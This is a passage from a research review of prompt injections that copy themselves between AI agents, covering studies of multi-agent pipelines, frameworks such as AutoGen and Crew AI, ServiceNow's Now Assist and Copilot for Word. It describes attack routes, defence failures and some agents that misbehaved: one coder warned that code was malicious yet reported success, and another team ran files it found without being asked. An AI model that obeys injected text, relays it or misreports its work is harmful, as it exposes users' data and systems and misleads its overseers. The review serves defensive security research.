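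Lee and Tiwari conclude from the falling percentages that the infection spreads more efficiently in larger populations. But each larger town took more turns to infect. Only the number of turns per agent fell, and that would happen with any exponential spread. On the logistic curve, the time until only one agent remains uninfected is 2 ln(N − 1)/β, which grows much more slowly than N. Fitting β to the town of 10 gives a prediction for the others.

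| Agents | Turns to full infection | Prediction of the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 4.7 (used to set β) |
| 20 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 30 | about 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 40 | about 9.7 | 7.8 |
| 50 | about 10.7 | 8.3 |

The curve fits the results for towns of up to 30 agents. In the two largest towns, the infection spread more slowly than the curve predicts, so the experiment gives no evidence that a larger town in itself helps the infection spread.

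Another difference between the town and a chain is that one carrier in the town can infect several agents. In a straight chain under local messaging, each agent has only one successor, so an infection can continue but never multiply. Epidemiologists measure this kind of spread from case to case with the reproduction number R₀, the average number of new cases that one case causes in a population without any infections. An outbreak grows when R₀ is above 1. For attacks that spread between language-model agents, *AgentWorm* (2026) calculates R₀ as the number of contacts times the chance of infection per contact. For MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models it tested, this gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2. With the same 0.84 chance at each passage, an infection would get through a chain of five passages only 42% of the time.

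Repeated meetings also help the infection spread. Agents in a town may hear the text from several neighbours, whereas an agent in a straight chain reads it once. *AgentWorm* found that repeating the attack over several turns raised infection rates in most of the models it tested, including one that was infected on 54% of first attempts. At that rate, two independent attempts would succeed at least once 79% of the time.

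Earlier in 2024, Gu and colleagues had simulated similar pairwise chats with agents that exchange images. In a population of 256, ordinary prompt injections placed in text or images infected no agents. An attacker who worked through the agents one after another could at best reach an eighth of them in 32 rounds, while the self-spreading image reached all of them. In a population of about a million, they planted the image with 1,024 agents, and nearly every agent was infected before the 32nd round. The number of carriers had to grow 1,024-fold, which takes at least ten rounds if each carrier can infect only one partner per round. The gap between self-spreading and ordinary injections is much larger than any in Lee and Tiwari's chain, probably because no framework in these chats delivers a non-spreading text to every agent.

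### How the infection kept itself in memory

Each agent in the town had its own history and couldn't see all of its past conversations at once. Before an agent spoke, the software chose three of its memories to retrieve by combining scores for recency, relevance and importance. The recency score fell exponentially with the number of turns since the memory was last retrieved. The relevance score measured how similar the memory was to the current topic. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10.

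An infected agent passes the hostile text on only if it retrieves that text from memory, which makes the attack harder. But the model that rates memories also reads the text, so the attack can target that model too. Lee and Tiwari added an instruction telling that model to give the highest rating, then compared the scores with and without the instruction, averaging over 100 runs.

| Model giving the rating | Importance without the instruction | Importance with it |
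|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.94 | 10.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 9.84 |

The infection survived in the town only with the added instruction. Without it, the number of infected agents fell to zero after three turns. Lee and Tiwari explain that agents retrieved memories with higher scores instead of the injected text. With the instruction, the text started with the top importance score, and each retrieval renewed its recency score, which made the next retrieval more likely.

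The spread through the town is less general than the growth curves suggest, because they describe a text written for this particular memory system, and the same text without one sentence didn't spread. A fixed chain doesn't rate its messages, so it doesn't have this obstacle. In the purchasing pipeline, memory would matter only if the agents kept notes between jobs. A text from one supplier's PDF might then reappear when the manager compares another supplier's prices.

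### How much weight the numbers can bear

Lee and Tiwari wrote the attack, built the team and defined success, so the attacker in their experiments knew the roles and order of the agents, which an outsider would have to guess. This advantage probably made their success rates higher than a supplier with a hostile PDF could expect against an unfamiliar company. *ACIArena* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that cascade through teams of agents, similarly criticizes much earlier research for tailoring its attacks to specific systems or roles.

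Other features of the experiments may make the rates understate what an attacker could achieve. Lee and Tiwari wrote their text by hand, and they note that attackers can also generate such texts with algorithms, which may get past defences that stop handwritten ones. They also used a single design for several roles and tools, without adjusting it to each document. A determined attacker who could test repeatedly on a copy of the target might do better. The rates show what one competent attempt achieved, and should not be read as typical or as the best possible result.

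Using synthetic documents mostly affects the first step, when the document reader reads the injected text. Real price lists and email threads are long and messy, and an instruction buried on page 30 might influence the document reader less than one in a short made-up email. Once the document reader has repeated the injected text in its message, the later agents read that message, whatever the original document looked like. The synthetic material is therefore a bigger problem for the overall success rates than for the comparison between replicating and non-replicating versions, which were tested on the same material.

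The results are also limited because the team was built for the experiment, with a fixed order and few roles. Lee and Tiwari call it a basic architecture. They believe the attack also applies to more complex systems, because self-copying text can spread wherever agents communicate. The town experiment supports that belief for agents that chat in pairs, but it provides little evidence about teams in which an orchestrator decides whether an agent gets a turn.

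Both models came from OpenAI, which has since replaced them with several newer generations. Lee and Tiwari mention preliminary tests on Anthropic's Claude that showed similar vulnerabilities, but computing costs kept them from completing those tests, and they left Llama and Gemini for later work. *AgentWorm* tested five newer models in 2,250 trials, with 50 for each combination of model, attack route and payload, and counted an attack as successful only if it met three conditions at once. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time even on Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model. The attack and the setting differed from Lee and Tiwari's, so comparing the two sets of rates doesn't show whether models have become harder to infect, but self-spreading text still worked on models released well after GPT-4o.

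Lee and Tiwari's success rates come from the October 2024 version of their paper. They later published the work with a third author, Brando Miranda, at the workshops of ESORICS, a European conference on computer security. ESORICS's *Workshop Schedule* (2025) lists their talk for 26 September 2025 in SECAI, one of the workshops held in Toulouse. In Springer's volume of revised selected papers, the chapter runs ten pages, 511 to 520. The main text of the 2024 version alone ran onto a tenth page before the references, so the chapter is probably a condensed account. It isn't an independent repetition of the experiments.

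## Where along a chain of agents does an infection stop?

In the experiments that followed an injection from agent to agent, it mostly stopped when an agent left the attacker's instructions out of the text it wrote for the next agent. A success rate for the whole attack doesn't show where failed attempts stopped, because it counts only the attempts that reached the end.

Suppose a test of the purchasing pipeline finds that no records ever leave the company. The document reader may never have opened the page with the hidden text, or it may have read the text and left it out of its report. It may have passed the text to a database agent that refused to act on it, or the database agent may have complied and only the coder refused. The success rate is 0% in each case, but the company should draw different lessons. If the reader drops the text, the company could change the coder's model without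 much risk, but changing the reader's model might expose the records. If only the coder refuses, the records already reach the one agent that can send them out.

### Tracking a marker through four stages

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, put a unique random code into every injected text to find the point of failure. Their logging software searched each tool call for the code and recorded how far it had got. In the test most like a pipeline, agent A reads a poisoned web page and writes a summary to a shared memory. Agent B reads the summary and emails a report. The two agents have no other contact. The injected text contains an instruction to send an extra report to an address the attacker controls. The proper report still goes out, so a person who checks only whether the job got done will notice nothing.

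| Stage | Where the marker appears | What happened if it gets no further |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | In a tool result, such as the text of the web page | Agent A left it out of the summary |
| Persisted | In what agent A writes to memory | Agent B never read the summary |
| Relayed | In what agent B reads from memory | Agent B read the order and didn't act on it |
| Executed | In an outgoing tool call, such as an email | The attack succeeded |

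The study covers 950 runs from March and April 2026, of which 764 used text and 186 used PDFs. It tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek Chat v3, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic.

In the text runs, the marker reached every model every time, largely because the task itself sent the agent to the poisoned source. Wang and Zhang count 764 attacked runs, but 256 of those were controls without an attack. GPT-5-mini was never exposed in its 18 PDF runs. It didn't call the tool that opens the file, perhaps because the tool's format didn't suit it, and the researchers left the model out of that part of the analysis.

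What happened next varied by model. Wang (2026) is an earlier, single-author version of the paper, and its tables give the counts for the relay test, in which both agents ran on the same model.

| Model | Runs | Marker in the summary | Marker in an outgoing email |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
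| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are identical because agent B carried out the order whenever the marker got into the summary. Every attack that failed in this test therefore failed while agent A was writing the summary. A company that looked only at agent B's emails might wrongly conclude that agent B had resisted those attacks, which never reached it.

None of the 40 summaries from the two Claude models contained the injected text, but Wang and Zhang's 95% interval still allows a true rate of up to about 8%, and 3 of 20 is compatible with anything from 5% to 36%. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness in word choice, to zero. Runs with the same task and the same injected text then tend to give nearly the same result, so twenty of them carry less information than twenty independent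 attempts. All the runs also used one type of task, summarising and emailing, and the injected orders were blunt. The tests don't show whether the Claude models dropped the text because they recognised an attack or because it was unrelated to the subject of the page. If it was because the text was unrelated, a subtler order worded as part of the subject might survive.

### What a surviving marker means

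A marker in the summary shows that part of the injected text survived one round of summarizing. Prompt infection needs the whole injected text to survive each hop. In Wang and Zhang's relay, the text only had to reach agent B and trigger an email, and there was no third agent to infect. The test is therefore closer to Lee and Tiwari's non-replicating attack, and its 100% result for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek shouldn't be read as the per-hop rate of a self-replicating attack.

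The marker can also produce wrong counts. A model that quoted the code while explaining its refusal would count as having carried out the order. Wang and Zhang inspected 22 successful attacks by hand and found no such case, but the counts for the text tests add up to 49 successes, so they seem to have checked fewer than half. The software also counts a text as clean if an agent rewords the order and drops the code, even if the reworded order would still work on the next agent.

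In the PDF runs, agent A opened a PDF and summarised it to memory for agent B, with three runs for each combination of model and attack. When both agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, the marker reached agent B every time. Agent B never put it in an email when the injected text was visible at the end of the document, but did so in one of three runs when the text was in tiny white print that a person can't see. The program that extracts text from PDFs had put the white print before the abstract, and Wang and Zhang think this position made the model more likely to comply.

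### One model writes, another reads

Wang and Zhang then gave the two agents different models and tested them on PDFs with visible injected text. The last row of the table repeats the result for two GPT-4o-mini agents as a comparison.

| Agent A (writes the summary) | Agent B (reads it and emails) | Marker in the summary | Marker in an outgoing email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
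| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat v3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Claude Haiku kept the injected text out when it wrote the summary, but obeyed it in two of three runs when it read a summary that GPT-4o-mini had written. Wang and Zhang conclude that the model's protection works when it writes but not when it reads, and advise operators to put a carefully tested model wherever agents write to shared memory. They call the asymmetry a hypothesis because they ran each pair of models only three times, and their confidence interval for the two-in-three rate is 21% to 94%.

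Another of their tests complicates the hypothesis. The researchers put a poisoned record in memory before the session began, and a single agent read it and emailed a summary. Claude Haiku read the record in 20 runs and never obeyed it, so it can resist an order when reading. DeepSeek obeyed none of 24 planted records but all 8 summaries that another agent had written to the same memory. Wang and Zhang suggest that DeepSeek trusts stored records less than fresh tool results, but that doesn't explain why it obeyed the summaries in the relay, where agent B also read from memory. Perhaps an order becomes more persuasive once another agent has worked it into a summary. The planted records may also have been less convincing. Nobody has run the test that would settle this, which is to put the same words in memory once as a planted record and once as another agent's summary.

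The pairs with GPT-4o-mini as reader again suggest that wording matters. GPT-4o-mini obeyed the order in all three runs when DeepSeek had written the summary, and in none of the three when another GPT-4o-mini had. Wang and Zhang attribute this to DeepSeek copying the order word for word, whereas GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it until it no longer sounded like an order. This explanation is plausible, but three runs per pair are too few to confirm it. Even if the writer made no difference, three successes and three failures would split this cleanly one time in ten.

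### Defences that checked the wrong text

The four-stage study also tested three simple defences and their combination, mostly on the two models that had passed everything on.

| Defence | Text it handles | Route that got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | What an agent is about to write to memory | A record planted in memory before the session |
| Detector, a second model | Outgoing tool calls | Orders arriving in web pages and PDFs |
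| Spotlighting, which wraps tool results in tags that mark them as documents | Tool results | Orders in tool results, despite the tags |
| All three together | All of the above | The two-agent relay and poisoned tool results |

In the relay and in the test with poisoned tool results, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek carried out the injected order every time under every defence. Spotlighting also lowered GPT-4o-mini's success at its proper task from 63% to 50%. Wang and Zhang attribute the defences' failure to a mismatch between the text each one inspects and the route the attack takes, and stress that the attacker didn't have to adapt to any of the defences.

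That explanation fits the planted record, which never passed through the filter. It fits spotlighting less well, because the defence wrapped tool results and the injection arrived in tool results. The models may have ignored the tags. The explanation also doesn't account for the keyword filter's failure in the relay, where agent A wrote the injected text to memory, which the filter checked. The same filter stopped every attack in the PDF runs. A keyword filter depends on the summariser's wording, so it may have caught one set of summaries and missed the other, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The PDF result again comes from cells of three runs, so it is weak evidence that a filter on memory writes works.

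### The same words in a different place

Models respond to where an instruction appears as well as to its wording. *GitInject* (2026) tested this on a single coding agent that works automatically on a software project. The attacker can put the injected text either in the project's configuration file, which the agent treats as standing instructions, or in the description of a proposed code change. An attack succeeded if the agent did what the text aimed at, either approving the change improperly or giving away an access token. The researchers had a language model write ten paraphrases for each of two attacks in each place, and ran each paraphrase once with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty in the configuration file succeeded and all twenty in the description failed, as the original texts had.

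In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) put byte-identical orders in three places: a component's error messages, a project document, and a log file. The attacker controls the component, which the agent has to use, such as a server that it is testing against. The researchers told the agent to read the document or log file when it contained the orders, so that every agent saw them. An attack succeeded if the agent used its tools to complete the harmful action, such as giving away an access key.

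| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Project document | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| Log file | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| Error message in response to the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Each figure comes from 45 runs, fifteen for each of three actions, and the gaps are far too wide to be due to chance. An agent trying to fix an error seems to treat the error message as advice on what to do next.

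This suggests that an injected order can gain authority when it passes from a supplier's document into another agent's report. An order too weak to make the agent that reads the document do anything harmful could still reach the database agent with more authority if the first agent repeats it. Neither study tested this on a chain of agents.

### Five hops out of five

Fu and colleagues tested a chain of coding agents linked only by files. The first agent received an order through an error message. The order was to collect the machine's IP address (its number on the network), send it to a test server, and create a new test file containing an equivalent order. A fresh agent with no shared history then ran that file and had to do the same for the next agent. A hop counted as a success only if the agent both sent the address and planted a working copy of the order, so this tested self-replication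 rather than the survival of a marker. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral's coding model Codestral-2508 each completed all five hops.

Fu and colleagues claim only that this is feasible, and give no rate per hop. An unbroken streak still sets a lower limit on that rate. If every hop succeeds independently with the same probability p, the lowest p that would still produce a streak of n hops at least one time in twenty solves

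pⁿ = 0.05, or p = 0.05^(1/n).

If an injected text passes five hops out of five, the lower bound on its success rate per hop is 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55, at one-sided 95% confidence. At that rate, it would survive ten hops about one time in four hundred.

| Successes without a failure | Lowest compatible rate per hop |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 8 | 69% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

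If the three models had the same per-hop rate, pooling their fifteen hops would raise the limit to 82%, but there is no particular reason to assume they do. Showing the 99% rate needed for a long chain would take about 300 hops without a failure.

The setting also made the attack more likely to spread. Collecting the IP address was among the easiest of the ten attacks in the paper, and had succeeded in all 300 runs of the main test. Planting a false login key succeeded in 80% of runs, and at that rate per hop a text would complete five hops only about a third of the time. Each new agent had to run the infected file as part of its task, so every copy was read.

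Chains that break carry more information, provided the count separates those that died from those that ran out of room. *Share-Borne AI Virus* uses an estimate of this kind. If Hᵣ is the deepest hop that run r reached, and D is the number of chains that stopped with time to spare, the rate per hop is

p̂ = Σ(Hᵣ − 1) / (Σ(Hᵣ − 1) + D).

Suppose one chain dies after its first hop, another dies after its third, and the last is still alive at its fifth when the simulation ends. Together they contain 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 successful continuations and two failures, so p̂ = 6/8 = 75%. Counting the surviving chain as dead would lower the estimate to 67%. The correction matters a lot in practice because, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 65 of the 69 chains in the study were still alive, or had no one left to infect, when the simulation ended.

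### Keeping the goal, losing the order to spread it

*Share-Borne AI Virus* studies infection outside a single team, among personal assistants that belong to different people and never talk to each other. The assistants read and write files for their users, and the users exchange the files. To pass on the infection, an assistant has to store the attacker's goal in its memory and later write it, with the order to spread it, into an unrelated file. The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people and tested four models. A language model judged what each memory and file contained.

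The study counted two degrees of infection. An assistant is "goal-infected" if its memory holds the attacker's goal, such as a preference for a certain brand, and "fully infected" if it also holds enough of the instructions to spread that goal. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants took up the goal but only 71% were fully infected. For the other three models, the gap was 6 to 12 percentage points. According to the study, agents often kept the goal but reworded the order to pass it on. Such an assistant may still do what the attacker wants, but it probably will not spread the infection.

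The attack behind these figures had help from a server run by the attacker. The injected instructions told each assistant to send new files to that server, which put a clean copy of the whole text into each file. An assistant only had to remember the goal and keep using the server. The researchers also tested a version without the server on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In that version, one seed file fully infected 21% of assistants, compared with about 71% in the strongest results with the server. The infection reached at least one assistant in 38% of runs, a second in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%.

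Most of that loss came from assistants leaving the attacker's text out of the files they wrote. Assistants that had the text in memory omitted it from 32% of their files at the first hop and from about 65% at the second and third. When they included it, the copy was mostly intact, and the order to spread appeared word for word in 72% to 80% of those files. The figures for the later hops come from only 14 and 5 files. Still, they suggest that an infection without outside help stops more often because an agent writes an ordinary document without it than because the wording degrades. The infection survived best in healthcare administration, where the files are structured briefings with room for standing notes. It reached a second assistant in half of those runs, compared with 10% to 30% in the personal settings.

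*AgentWorm* did find decay through rewording. In ten chains for each combination of route and payload, with up to five hops, the infection went past four hops on average when the agents passed it on as a fixed link or a file, because no model had to write the text out again. When each agent wrote its own message, the mean chain was 3.0 hops and the chance per hop 0.74. The messages lost authority on the way, with a coordinator's directive turning into a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions grew vaguer. The two figures are consistent with a constant rate of loss. If the first hop always succeeds, the expected length is

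1 + 0.74 + 0.74² + 0.74³ + 0.74⁴ ≈ 3.0.

The version of the Share-Borne attack without a server spread at an estimated rate of 0.73 per hop, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.85. The two rates are close partly by luck, because the settings are so different, but both are far too low to sustain an infection along a long chain.

Memory that rewrites what it stores has a similar effect. *Zombie Agents* (2026), which studies injections that try to stay in one agent's memory, found that its cumulative attack success rate fell to about 12% under one method of rewriting and to between 3% and 15% under another. The paper attributes this to the rewriting sometimes discarding wordy injections as noise. This is consistent with what Mahoney, Erichson and Wei saw in their pipelines with summarising agents, though they add that the protection takes extra computation and time.

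These systems rewrite text for reasons other than safety, and an attacker can design text to survive the rewriting. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) lists the same losses, including weaker authority, missing details and lost copying instructions, and then searches for texts that survive them. One language model proposes a text, another imitates an agent that summarises or paraphrases it, and a third judges whether the attack would still work. The rates above apply to texts that agents happened to drop, and such a search would presumably raise them.

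### When an infected file waits, or an agent refuses

An infection also stops if no agent reads it. In the Share-Borne simulations, assistants that read an infected file adopted its goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But when an uninfected assistant opened a file, that file was infected only 18% to 55% of the time. The study therefore attributes slow spread mainly to how rarely uninfected assistants opened infected files.

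In a straight chain under local messaging, a refusal stops the infection, but when agents share files, the infected file stays available to others after one agent refuses. In a simulation with 30 assistants running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the first assistant to read one of the three planted files never adopted the goal. Three others later read the same file and adopted it, and they and the assistants infected after them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. If the purchasing pipeline's document reader resists the supplier's PDF but the PDF stays in a shared folder, the next agent to open it reads the same text and may be running on a different model.

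## Does it work on real agent frameworks and products?

Researchers have spread injected instructions between agents in widely used agent frameworks and in commercial products, but there is no publicly confirmed case of criminals doing the same. Most of the experiments described so far used teams the researchers had built themselves. In March 2025, Triedman and colleagues attacked three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, changing their default settings as little as possible.

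### A false status report

The attack exploits the status reports that an orchestrator uses to choose the next agent, such as the document reader's message that a price list is a scanned image. The attacker puts a fake error message in a file or web page. It says that the content can't be accessed in the normal way and that another agent has to run the file. The agent that opens the file reports this to the orchestrator, as it should with a real error. The orchestrator then tells the code-running agent to run the file, which contains the attacker's program.

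Each agent can do this while trying to help the user. In computer security, this is known as the "confused deputy" problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. Triedman and colleagues argue that the agents in effect launder the attacker's request, because it reaches the orchestrator as the output of a trusted agent.

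The injected text therefore doesn't need to include an order to copy itself. In a team with an orchestrator, the file reader reports directly to the agent that commands all the others, so the text only has to be passed on once, and the orchestrator can put the next order in its own words. The part that has to survive is also short and relevant to the task, so even an agent that summarises has a reason to keep it. This explanation fits Fu and colleagues' finding that coding agents obeyed an order far more often when it appeared in an error message than in a document or log file.

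### Web pages that led to running code

The researchers tested AutoGen with three ways of deciding which agent acts next: Magentic-One, which keeps a task ledger; Selector, which has an orchestrator but no ledger; and a round robin. They ran Crew AI with its default orchestrator and MetaGPT with its Data Interpreter. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the Gemini models didn't work in Crew AI.

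In the main test, a user asked the team to look at a web page that directed the agents to download a file. The researchers wrote three versions of the error message and two wordings of the user's request, and planned ten runs of each combination, or 60 runs for each pairing of orchestrator and model. The payload was a reverse shell, a program that connects the user's computer to the attacker's and gives the attacker control. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the team reached the point of running that program, but they had altered the code-running agent to write a marker to a file instead of running it.

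| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not tested |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% |
| Crew AI, default | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% |

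Triedman and colleagues report average success rates across models of 45% to 64%, depending on the orchestrator. The round robin with GPT-4o-mini ran the code every time. If those were 60 independent runs, the true rate is at least 95%, by the same calculation as for the unbroken streaks of hops.

The paper seems to have swapped the headings on its AutoGen averages for web pages and local files. Averaging its figures for the four models gives 67%, 70% and 77% for web pages and 58%, 64% and 58% for local files, but the paper prints these numbers under the opposite headings. If the figures for the individual models are in the right place, attacks through web pages succeeded in about 45% to 77% of runs. Either way, a malicious page took over these teams roughly half the time or more.

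The round robin has no orchestrator that chooses the next agent, so the false report can't change the order of turns. The attack still worked, perhaps because the code-running agent gets a turn every round and reads what the others have written.

### What the older attacks and the direct requests show

The last column of the table covers three templates for indirect prompt injection from earlier research. They almost never led agents to run code, which Triedman and colleagues take as evidence that their attack is a new kind of threat. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, because a false error message in a web page is also text that an outsider plants in content a model reads. The comparison does show that a team's resistance to generic injections is a poor guide to its resistance to text that resembles its own status reports. The researchers didn't adapt the older templates to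 the frameworks, so the near-zero rates don't show how well revised versions would do.

They also asked the teams directly to run malicious code. GPT-4o refused in 72% of these runs and never ran the code, but the malicious web page got it to do so in 58% to 90% of runs. GPT-4o-mini refused 86% of direct requests and complied with 6%. The two Gemini models never refused and ran the code about 40% of the time. For the OpenAI models at least, testing whether a model refuses harmful requests would have missed the weakness, because an order to run a file so that the user can see its contents doesn't look like a harmful request.

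Some frameworks were much more vulnerable to one kind of input than to another. MetaGPT with GPT-4o ran the code in 90% of runs with the web page but only 8% with a local file. In AutoGen, the attack succeeded in about 20% of runs with a page that contained both the false message and the program, and in 27% to 36% with a screenshot that had no readable text. The researchers also recorded a video of themselves reciting the attack text. The agents transcribed it, and the attack occasionally worked.

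Stealing data was harder than running code. Crew AI was the only one of the frameworks that supported stored user data, and there the agents had to compile a personal profile, download a program and use it to send the profile out. With GPT-4o in every role, the web version of this attack succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with 62% for the reverse shell. The researchers attribute the gap to the number of steps.

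### Refusals that the team worked around

Some attacks succeeded even after an agent had recognised the danger. In one Crew AI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to read it safely. It created and read a harmless dummy file, noticed that this wasn't what the user wanted, then went back and ran the attacker's file. In an AutoGen run, the coder refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it.

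In several other Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but it told the orchestrator that it had succeeded. The orchestrator acted on that report rather than the warnings and ordered the agent to run the code.

A refusal that would end the attack in a straight chain can look to an orchestrator like any other failure, and an orchestrator has the job of finding another way when an agent fails. If each attempt leads to the harmful step with probability q, and the orchestrator makes r independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

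1 − (1 − q)ʳ.

With q = 0.3, one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 66% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has refused once is likely to refuse again, but the other agents may have different instructions or run on a different model. Triedman and colleagues describe these cases without counting them, so they show that a team can get past a refusal, but not how often this happens.

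In another AutoGen run, the team described a harmless file as requested, then explored the folder without being asked, found the attack files that the researchers kept there, and ran one of them.

These experiments leave out some obstacles a real attacker would face. In nearly every run the user asked for the malicious content, but a real attacker has to lure someone into doing so. The researchers also left defences for future work. Many deployments run the code in a container, an isolated environment that keeps the attacker away from the rest of the computer, though the attacker could still reach any data inside it. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are now old models.

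### ServiceNow: one agent recruits another

In 2025, the security company AppOmni demonstrated a similar misuse of trusted agents in Now Assist, the AI system of ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle support tickets. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, found that an agent with few abilities could recruit a more powerful one (The Hacker News, November 2025).

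Costello set up an ordinary user account that could create tickets but not read other people's, and used it to file a ticket with injected instructions in its description. An administrator then asked a ticket-sorting agent to process it. The instructions told the agent to get the contents of a second ticket, which Costello couldn't open, and to get help from other agents if it couldn't do this itself. The platform found an agent that manages records, and that agent copied the confidential contents into Costello's ticket.

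The attack worked because the agents acted with the administrator's privileges, not those of the person who wrote the ticket, which makes it another case of the confused deputy. The text again didn't have to copy itself to reach another agent, as it would in a fixed chain, because the platform searched for suitable helpers. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

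Three default settings made the recruiting possible. Both available language models supported the search for other agents, the platform put agents on the same channel into one team, and it marked new agents as discoverable. ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation without changing it. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI". Customers therefore have to protect themselves, for example by limiting which tools agents can use without a person's approval, since the attack only works where agents use their tools on their own.

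AppOmni describes the case in detail but gives no success rate, and it sells a product that monitors such agents. Its account is still credible on the main point, because the agents' vendor confirmed the behaviour and disputed only whether it was a fault.

### Copilot for Word: a document that copies its instructions

In July 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published a self-replicating attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word, an assistant that drafts and edits documents. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, the attack hides instructions in a Word file so that people can't see them but the model can read them. When Copilot used the file as source material for a financial report, it halved the figures and copied the hidden instructions into the new document. That document could infect the next one, even after Måløy had removed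 the original file.

Willison's *AI Worming through Word* (2026) described this as an upgrade from prompt injection to a full self-replicating worm. But a document carries the infection from one Copilot session to another, and it doesn't spread without people. Each hop needs another drafting or editing step with the infected file among Copilot's sources, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* (2026). The user doesn't have to choose that file, because Copilot can find it while searching the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. Smith's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026) notes, though, that Måløy didn't show anything happening when a person simply received or opened the file.

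Microsoft had almost five months to repair the problem before Måløy published.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| Early April | Microsoft releases a new editing feature that stops the original wording; Måløy later gets a reworded text past it |
| 14 July | Microsoft moves Copilot for Word to the newer model GPT-5.5 |
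| 15 July | Måløy's attack works again, on GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes the method but withholds the text |

*A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) is the source for the date of Microsoft's confirmation, and it also reports that no fix was in place when Måløy published. Microsoft pointed to its strategy of layered protection and advised customers to be cautious with unknown content and check Copilot's output. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Microsoft's measures blocked the original texts, but that Måløy could still reproduce the same class of attack with modified ones.

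Microsoft had more success fixing two related problems that Måløy found in the same year. A web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory, and iTnews reports that Microsoft fixed this for all customers. Hidden instructions in emails could also mislead Copilot in Outlook, but that fix works only if a customer has switched on a specific setting. Neither attack had to copy itself from document to document, which is hard to block because Copilot is designed to write text based on source documents.

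The press accounts give no success rate, so it is unclear how often a copy would survive in ordinary office work. Someone else would also have to use the altered report as source material, so reports that people reuse every quarter would suit the attack best.

*AgentWorm* reports how often a self-replicating attack succeeded on software that people use. The researchers attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands and send messages for its owner and has more than 40,000 active installations. The attack succeeded in 63% of all trials. An adapted version infected Hermes Agent, an independently developed system, at a comparable rate. The researchers ran every trial on isolated private networks and attacked no real users.

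### Relays between connected agents

In October 2026, several news outlets reported on independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin's study of how agents pass instructions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic launched in 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The French news article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* names six organisations that acknowledged vulnerabilities related to MCP over five months: Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government.

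In the attacks, a malicious instruction reaches a helper agent, such as one that translates text or analyses data. These agents often have weak safeguards or none. The helper passes the instruction on as a normal task, and the next agent carries it out because it trusts agents inside the company. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting", because the instruction may arrive through MCP and continue through a different standard for agent communication. Each standard checks its own inputs, but neither checks the trust between them. The published accounts contain no sign that the instructions copied themselves, so the attacks are more like relayed orders than an infection.

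The accounts describe the vendors' repairs for only two of the organisations. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) gives the details.

| | Google | Rapid7 |
|---|---|---|
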